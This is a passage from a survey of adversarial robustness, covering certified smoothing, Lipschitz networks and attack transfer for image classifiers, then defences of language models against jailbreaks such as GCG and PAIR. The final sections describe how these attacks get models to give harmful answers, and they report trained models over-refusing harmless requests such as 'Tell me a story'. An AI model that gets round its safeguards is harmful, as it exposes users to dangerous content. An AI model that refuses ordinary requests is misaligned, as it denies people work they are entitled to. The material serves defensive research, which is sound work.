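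The best noise level varies from image to image, so Sun and colleagues choose it separately for each one. Simply letting a network pick σ would invalidate the proof, because an attacker could change the image to make the network pick a different value. They proved that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee this, they smooth the network that picks σ as well. It returns a class, such as "0.5", along with its own certified radius R_σ. The classifier then votes using that noise level and gets a radius R_c, and the final certificate is

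R = the smaller of R_σ and R_c

The chances of error in the two votes add up, so each vote is allowed half of the 0.1% total. Certification took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

Their ImageNet results compare this with fixed noise and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
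| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues' method beats Multiscale at the middle radii. But fixed noise of σ = 0.5 beats both at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, even though its classifier was not fine-tuned. The fixed-noise score drops to zero at radius 2.0 because 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.20σ, or 1.6. Choosing the noise for each image therefore makes sense when one system has to certify a wide range of radii. For a single radius in this table, a well-chosen fixed σ is simpler and about as good or better.

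### Cheaper certificates

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at 110 seconds each, would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Several papers from 2026 reduce the computing time, usually by weakening the certificate's guarantee.

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the unaltered image. They then measure on held-out images how much it overestimates the winning share and choose a safety margin m that covers nearly all the errors. If the surrogate predicts a share q, the radius is

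R = σΦ⁻¹(q − m)

A certificate takes one pass through the surrogate instead of up to 10,000 through the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing. Preparing the training data takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 queries.

The guarantee holds with high probability for a new image from the same source as the held-out ones. It does not cover an image that an attacker has already altered, because that image does not come from the same source. The attacker may also be able to fool the surrogate, which is an ordinary network. The method is therefore safer for measuring a model's robustness on clean images than for checking inputs from strangers.

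Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, deal with altered inputs directly. They also replace the slow certificate with a quick test, but set its threshold strictly enough to allow for any change within the radius. Some inputs whose prediction an attack has changed may still pass, but on average these make up at most a chosen share of all inputs, here 5%. For ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.06% of inputs, while 56.11% passed the quick test with 51 copies, 50 of them for the vote on the label. Running the full procedure on inputs that failed the quick test raised the share to 72.35%, with an average of 829 copies.

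Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this guarantee is also an average over inputs. An attacker who finds an input that the test wrongly approves can reuse it, which an ordinary certificate would prevent.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the passes through the network by approximating it as linear around the image. They can then calculate how the noise spreads to the logits and sample from a simple distribution over the class probabilities. The method needs no training on noise and ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, a linear approximation is accurate for small changes, and smoothing noise is large. Their confidence limit covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution but not the error in the approximation itself, so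 their radii are less secure than Cohen and colleagues'.

Discarding some noisy copies before the vote can make the standard formula wrong. A system might, for example, drop copies that the network classifies with low confidence. If it drops nine out of ten and 90% of the rest vote for A, then A has only 9% of all the copies, but the theorem is about the share of all copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give an example with σ = 1 where the remaining votes imply a radius of 0.19 but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects this. In the example, the two classes then have 18.4% and 13.6% of all copies, and

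R = ½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) ≈ 0.10

Khilji and colleagues also found answers that changed inside the calculated radius when they tested a published confidence filter, AuditVotes.

### Certificates without sampling

A network can also have a certificate built into its design. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If this holds for a network's scores, measured by Euclidean length, the certified radius is

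R = (highest score − second-highest score)/(√2 L)

One pass through the network gives both scores, so the certificate is free of sampling error. Smoothing works in a related way, since the noise limits the change in Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share to at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This bound gives a second proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

It is hard to keep L small without making the network too weak to classify well. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks of up to two billion parameters from operations that never enlarge a change in their input. The table compares its best results with recent smoothing results.

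| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | LipNeXt with generated images | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | LipNeXt with generated images | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 63.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser, adversarial noise | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% |
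| ImageNet, 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser, adversarial noise | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | Diffusion denoiser, adversarial noise | 40% | 68% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy, but SmoothAdv certifies more images at a slightly larger radius. On ImageNet, smoothing leads by more than 40 points at a radius of 1.0, and a sample of only 100 images cannot explain a gap that large. Some of that lead may come from the large pre-trained classifier and diffusion model that smoothing can use unchanged, whereas a Lipschitz network needs its own architecture and training. LipNeXt is faster because it needs only one pass for each certificate, while Hedayatnia and colleagues denoise and classify 10,000 noisy copies.

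## Do the defences protect against changes they were not trained on?

A certificate covers only the changes inside its radius, and adversarial training has a similar limit. The training objective penalises only errors on changes within the chosen budget, so a network could reach the lowest possible training loss and still fail on changes just outside that budget.

Even a CIFAR-10 network that resisted every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 would be guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 8/255, because a longer change could fall entirely on one colour value and so exceed the ℓ∞ limit. The usual ℓ2 budget is 16 times that length.

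A linear model shows when the difference matters. If the model uses k colour values, each with a weight of size m, the worst changes shift its score by

(8/255)mk under the ℓ∞ budget, and 0.5m√k under the ℓ2 budget

The ℓ2 attack does more damage when k is below about 254. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours a small sum of absolute weights. A model can achieve this by relying on few values, which leaves it more exposed to ℓ2 attacks.

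### From ℓ∞ training to ℓ2 attacks

In practice, much of the protection does carry over. Huang and colleagues tested networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks under both norms, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Network | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, 34 layers | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| The same, with diffusion features | 57.71% | 66.10% |
| Wide residual network, 70 layers, generated images | 70.69% | 69.78% |
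| A redesigned version of the 70-layer network | 71.07% | 68.71% |
| Medium transformer, generated images | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| The same, with diffusion features | 72.03% | 73.68% |

Diffusion features helped more against ℓ2 attacks than against the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. But the redesigned residual network did slightly better against ℓ∞ attacks and about a point worse against ℓ2 attacks.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores diverge further on ImageNet. Without generated images, a ConvNeXt-B scored 49.40% at ℓ∞ 4/255 and 40.01% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while a ViT-B/16 transformer scored 51.62% and 53.26%. Adding generated images raised the transformer's ℓ∞ score by 3.3 points but lowered its ℓ2 score by 2.5. A small gain on an ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore poor evidence of a gain against other kinds of perturbation.

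### New attacks and new images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models in two ways. They first kept the usual test images and changed the attack. Their six new attacks for CIFAR-10 were:

- an ℓ∞ attack with a larger budget, 12/255;
- an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5;
- ReColor, which remaps the colours of the image;
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly and so bends the image;
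- PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by a measure of how different two images look, computed from a network's internal values.

They then kept the attack size at 8/255 and changed the images. Half of this score came from four other image collections with the same ten classes, and half from the 15 kinds of corruption in the standard benchmark. Because this took many tests, they used a faster attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's.

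| Training | Usual images and attack | New images | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 70 layers | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Wong and colleagues, one-step | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Some of the loss on new images is ordinary error, since the top network's accuracy without an attack also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%. But the attack also became more effective. About 76% of the network's correct answers on the usual images stayed correct under attack, compared with 58% on the new ones.

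Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most points. But the top network keeps a larger share of its robustness (63%) than the one-step network does (58%) on new images, so progress on the standard test carries over to new images. It carries over less well to new attacks, where the top network leads the one-step network by only 11 points, compared with 19 on new images and 27 on the standard test.

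How well robustness carries over depends heavily on the kind of attack. Across the models, robustness to the training attack was a good predictor of robustness to other norms, larger budgets and ReColor, but it had almost no relationship with robustness to StAdv or LPA. For example, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD scored 49.4% on the usual test and averaged 45.5% under the two new norm-based attacks, but only 19.1% under the other four.

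Li and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to a hypothetical CIFAR-10 network with perfect robustness on the standard test. It would score 66% on new images and 52% against new attacks. A similar ImageNet network would score 43% on new images. These are long extrapolations, as no CIFAR-10 model in the study scored much above 70% on the standard test, but they suggest that improving that score will not fully protect models on new images or against new attacks.

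A few models do much better than the trend. One that rescales the features and weights in its last layer ranked 70th on the usual test, with 53.8%. Against new attacks it scored 46.2%, ahead of the top network. The four attacks that do not use a norm ran for a fixed number of steps, so stronger versions might reduce this lead.

Extra training data made the models more robust under both kinds of shift. Collected and generated images helped about equally, except that collected images protected against new attacks more than expected from the models' ordinary robustness.

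### Rotations, patches and overlays

Shifting a photograph by one pixel or rotating it slightly hardly changes how it looks, but it moves every sharp edge and changes some pixel values by far more than 8/255. Norm-based training does not guarantee robustness to such changes. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack, including spatial and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks. The seriousness of that result depends on how severe the strongest settings were.

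Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost its protection when changes exceeded the budget it was trained on. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) changed only background pixels, meaning those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, but by any amount. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line at a random angle across the digit also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the network.

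Training on one kind of overlay can protect against similar ones. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. This protected the networks against patterns of other shapes but not against patterns in new colours. Six people classified images with such patterns into ten classes, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% even at the heaviest setting.

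### Training against several attacks

One remedy is to include more attacks in training. For each image, the trainer can generate one adversarial example per attack and then minimise either the average loss or the largest loss. With four attacks, this takes roughly four times the computation. Picking one attack at random for each batch avoids the extra computation. Multi Steepest Descent builds a single adversarial example. At each iteration, it compares the steps for the different norms and takes the one that raises the loss most.

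Defences against different norms can favour opposite properties in a model. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input, so the worst ℓ1 attack on a linear model puts the whole budget on the input value with the largest weight. Resisting ℓ1 attacks therefore favours many small weights, whereas resisting ℓ∞ attacks favours relying on few input values.

Li and colleagues' results show the price on CIFAR-10. The networks in the middle two rows trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2, ReColor and StAdv attacks.

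| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 12/255 and ℓ2 0.5 | Colour, spatial and perceptual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD only | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| Four attacks, largest loss | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Perceptual attacks, with an added penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |

Minimising the largest loss raised the score in the last column by 11 points but lowered the score at ℓ∞ 8/255 by 24 points. The comparison is rough because the first network is a ResNet-18 and the others are larger ResNet-50s. The gains in the last column also overstate protection against unfamiliar attacks, because training in the middle rows included two of that column's four attacks.

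*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training against one attack affects robustness to others, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network. Training against norm-based attacks improved robustness to most of the colour and spatial attacks, but training against most of the colour and spatial attacks reduced robustness to norm-based ones. The sum of the effects was slightly negative. This may be partly because the network was already trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and so had more ℓ∞ robustness to lose.

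The standard summary of multi-norm results is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. It can be no higher than the network's lowest score on a single attack. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores. A network that scores 50% on one and 70% on the other would get 60% by that definition and at most 50% by the usual one. Attack budgets also vary. Jin and colleagues report union accuracy for one set of budgets with ℓ∞ at 2/255 and another with ℓ∞ at 8/255, and only results for the same set are comparable.

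### Natural corruptions: attacks or noise?

In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and moderate Gaussian noise did about equally well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that both methods depend heavily on their settings. They trained ResNet-18 networks and averaged accuracy over 15 corruptions:

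| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | – | 73.8% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| ℓ2 attacks, small budget | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Adversarial training with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 did not improve accuracy on corrupted images, while a budget of 1/255 raised it by eight points. Larger budgets reduce accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the best choice for images affected by bad weather or a poor camera. Training with small budgets also takes less compute, because one-step attacks work well at that size.

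Kireev and colleagues found that when noise was added to every training image, the network's loss was lowest close to the noise level used in training and rose for weaker noise. With σ = 0.05, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at a distance of about 2.8 from the original, so training does not directly train the network at shorter distances. Adversarial training covers the whole region within its budget and does not have this problem. For noise, Kireev and colleagues largely fixed it by leaving half the images unaltered, a method they took from *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

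In Kireev and colleagues' tests, adversarial training beat noise only when every training image was noisy. Adding noise to half the images gave the highest average accuracy, so the results only partly support their conclusion that adversarial training is better. The benchmark somewhat favours training with noise, since Gaussian noise is one of its 15 corruptions. Adversarial training improved accuracy on all four groups of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), whereas adding noise to every image reduced accuracy on the weather and digital groups. Neither method helped with fog or low contrast, as in Ford and colleagues' tests.

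The gains from adversarial training almost disappeared on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the best budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

### Are small changes the right test?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that small-norm attacks are a poor model of real attackers. They found more than fifty defence papers that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system whose attackers had to follow those rules. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers design their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag.

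A defence that lowers clean accuracy can even help such attackers. They can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, and a less accurate model fails sooner. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If c is the clean accuracy lost and r is the accuracy gained under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

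c/(c + r)

For Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, c is 7.9 points and r is 42.3, so attacks would have to make up about 16% of inputs. The share is about 5% for Wu and colleagues' large transformer, compared with the best ordinary model, if that ordinary model fails under every attack. Both figures apply only if attackers stay within the budget and all errors are equally harmful.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. FGSM errors have all these properties. He and his colleagues had meant the small-norm problem to be a toy one that was easy to score, and they hoped its solution would work elsewhere.

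A common reply to the objection is that a defence which fails this easy test will fail harder ones. This is true whenever the harder test also allows small changes, because the attacker can still use them. The argument does not apply to attackers who cannot control individual pixels, such as someone defacing a road sign. Defences that pass the easy test also often fail harder ones, as Li and colleagues' results for StAdv and LPA show. Small-norm tests are therefore useful for rejecting defences, but passing them is only a weak reason to trust a defence in use.

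### What would a robust model share with people?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blame adversarial examples on the huge range of images that networks accept as members of a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as every possible image to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the number of dimensions from how the samples vary:

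dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest, the result is 20.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies far more images as cats than people do, and most of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, any photograph of a dog should be close to it.

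They support the last step with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and typical radius R. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional regions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But that is still a distance of about 7, about four times the longest change that an 8/255 budget allows. A region's radius also matters, since a tiny ball can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be far from almost every image. High dimension alone therefore does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

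If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions, and this was true across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The regions in the most robust averaged about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as real photographs have. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions (80 to 140) as a horse, a dog or a deer. Tests on ImageNet showed the same trend.

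The 0.9 threshold makes this comparison uneven. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident, but robust ones are only 60–70% confident on images they classify correctly. The region sampled for a robust network therefore excludes many real photographs that it classifies correctly, and lower confidence may explain some of the fall in dimension. Gradient ascent from noise also may not produce typical members of the region.

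Salvatore and colleagues conclude that solving adversarial examples requires regions with as few dimensions as people's. The correlation is consistent with that, but low dimension could equally be a result of adversarial training. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions and see whether they became more robust, including to attacks such as StAdv. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, and their robustness scores cover only ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

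## Do the same defences work for language models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to misuse, and voting over randomly altered prompts stops some attacks, but researchers had to redesign both defences for text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway.

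An attacker who alters text has to swap whole tokens, because a token cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be changed by 8/255. The attacker may also rewrite the whole prompt, since it does not have to resemble the original. The aim of the defence differs too, because an image classifier should give a slightly altered image the same label, whereas a language model should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt looks like.

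Searching for attacks also takes far more computation. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can choose from about 10⁹⁰ strings and cannot move smoothly between them. GCG, a widely used automated attack that adds text to a request, needs about 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial example. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG with R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make a language model more robust to a range of attacks. The training took more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters.

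### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore attack the embeddings instead of the text. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps the min-max structure used for images. Each example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer h. The inner problem is to find the change δ that solves

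maximise log p(h | E(x) + δ), with each token's embedding moving by at most ε

where E(x) is the list of embeddings and p is the probability that the model gives an answer. Training then minimises the average of

−log p(y | E(x) + δ) + log p(h | E(x) + δ) − log p(u | z)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer h less likely. The third uses ordinary requests z with good answers u to keep the model useful. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as h becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely switch off the first two terms once they are low enough.

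Each attack takes ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model. The full training needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. The altered embeddings rarely match any real text, but training on them still protected five models of two to seven billion parameters against most of the text attacks tested. Fine-tuning one of the models in the same way without the attack gave no protection.

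Xhonneux and colleagues also found that standard tests of usefulness can miss excessive refusals because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When the template was used, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" because the harmful requests in its training had used the same kind of command. It answered politely phrased requests, including harmful ones.

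### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper in the network, to the activations that its layers pass on. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g is the part after it, the two steps are

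attacker: choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), h)

trainer: choose the parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where L is the loss for producing the given answer. In practice they attacked four evenly spaced layers together, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and changed only the activations for the prompt. They combined this with attacks on the embeddings. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Refusal training uses the same harmful requests without any perturbation.

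| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of six attacks | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Attack success, highest of the six | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The latent method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many on a similar model. The gap in GPU time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much as the latent method. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false alarms. Defences of this kind generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and Sheshadri and colleagues manually found prompts that defeated their own Llama-3 model.

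### Several attacks at once

An attacker needs only one method to work, so Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, counted a request as unsafe if any of their attacks succeeded on it. Their method, also called MixAT, starts from a paraphrase of the harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

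| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent attacks, more robust of two versions | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases in some batches, CAT in others | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT and GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases or embedding attacks alone left the model open to most harmful requests, but training on both blocked most of them. Adding GCG to the training halved the remaining failures at eight times the cost. The latent version in the table scored only 22.9% on MMLU, worse than guessing among four options, so its robustness had little value. With MixAT, Llama-3-8B also answered only 40.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.0%.

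These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The details of an attack can also change the ranking. The PAIR attack uses a second language model to rewrite requests. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 40% of requests to the R2D2 model and 10% of those to the CAT model. Dékány and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for a published CAT model.

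### Why might perturbed embeddings protect against altered text?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analysed a simplified transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a numerical problem, and it has to predict the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε. The attacker in the test instead alters the original inputs, changing the last M examples by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang proved that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

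(1 + Mρ²/N²)(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The singular values σ₁ to σ_d of the trained embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the limit, so perturbing embeddings in training can protect against changes to the inputs themselves.

The result only partly explains what happens in a chatbot. It treats inputs as lists of numbers, so an attacker can still make small changes. Doubling both ε and every singular value leaves the expression unchanged, so a model could cancel the benefit by enlarging its embeddings, much as Goodfellow and colleagues' networks enlarged their hidden values. If the embeddings stay fixed, the trained model's prediction in Fu and Wang's formula shrinks towards zero as ε grows. The model then becomes robust by ignoring its prompt, similar to a chatbot that refuses every request, and the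 constant in the limit hides the resulting errors.

The limit is lower when the singular values are similar in size, so Fu and Wang add a penalty to CAT for variance in these values. The table shows GCG's success rate and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a judge model prefers the tested model's ordinary answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG: original | CAT | CAT with penalty | Preferred: original | CAT | CAT with penalty |
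|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

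CAT took less than 17 minutes per model, but every model became less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness. Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful with the penalty than without it. But Fu and Wang also gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it, which could explain the difference. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect, so the experiments give little support to the advice about singular values drawn from the theory.

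### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all the attacked examples, so a few serious failures can get lost among many successes. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces the average with the worst weighted average that stays close to equal weights. It measures closeness by the KL divergence, which may be at most r. The training loss becomes the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

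λr + (λ + κ) log(average of exp(L/(λ + κ)))

where L is the loss on one attacked example and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This gives each example a weight proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, they get 45% and 55% of the weight, but if it is 1, the harder example gets 88%. WARDEN either learns λ during training or calculates the best value for each batch, and the rest of the training method stays the same.

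On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAT lowered average attack success from 10.0% to 5.6%. WARDEN made a larger difference to CAPO, a version of CAT that replaces the separate usefulness term with a loss that keeps the model close to the original. Average attack success fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model stayed almost as useful. On other models, the extra robustness sometimes came with far more refusals. On Zephyr, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN stopped every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests, while the other answered all of these requests but let 4.5% of attacks through.

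Zhang and colleagues' averages for WARDEN cover four kinds of attack but leave out PAIR and similar methods that rewrite the request. Those methods were among the most successful against CAT in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so WARDEN's low averages probably overstate its protection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known hard examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

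### Training without a target answer

The methods above build each attack around a particular harmful answer, so the model may see only a narrow range of failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, drop the target. Their method

1. adds one of K directions, v₁ to v_K, to the activations in an early layer;
2. measures the average change cₖ that each direction causes in a later layer, over a batch of harmful requests;
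3. adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are c₁ to c_K;
4. trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction, while keeping its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The nuclear norm is large when the changes are strong and differ in direction. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles but only 1.41 if they are identical. Each change also has to be similar across requests, or it would cancel out in the average. The learned directions produced different kinds of harmful answer, such as role-play, code and text in other languages.

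The table shows Chen and colleagues' results, averaged over seven attacks. The harm score runs from 0 to 100, and the figure in brackets is the share of harmless borderline requests that the model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 (5.6%) | 15.7 (10.0%) | 50.8 (1.2%) |
| Latent attacks with a target answer | 10.2 (21.5%) | 6.6 (38.4%) | 12.7 (4.7%) |
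| Target-free latent attacks | 4.1 (12.5%) | 4.2 (19.5%) | 5.3 (4.2%) |

The target-free method had lower harm scores and fewer unnecessary refusals than the method with a target on all three models, although it still refused more often than the original models. Its clearest advantage was against requests disguised as code, where its harm score on Qwen was 6.3, compared with 19.9 for the method with a target. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as using all 512, which supports the idea that variety matters more than number. The rates of unnecessary refusal may be artificially low, because the training data included other requests from the same benchmark.

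### Voting over altered prompts

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to pixels, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that such noise has no direct meaning for discrete tokens. Defenders can instead hide or replace parts of the text. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) hides random words in each copy of a text and takes a vote over the resulting labels. If each copy of a 100-word text shows only ten words and an attacker replaces three of the 100, about 27% of copies will show at least one replaced word, so the attack can change at most that share of the votes. A label with more than 77% of the vote therefore keeps its majority. This certificate covers classification but not free-form answers.

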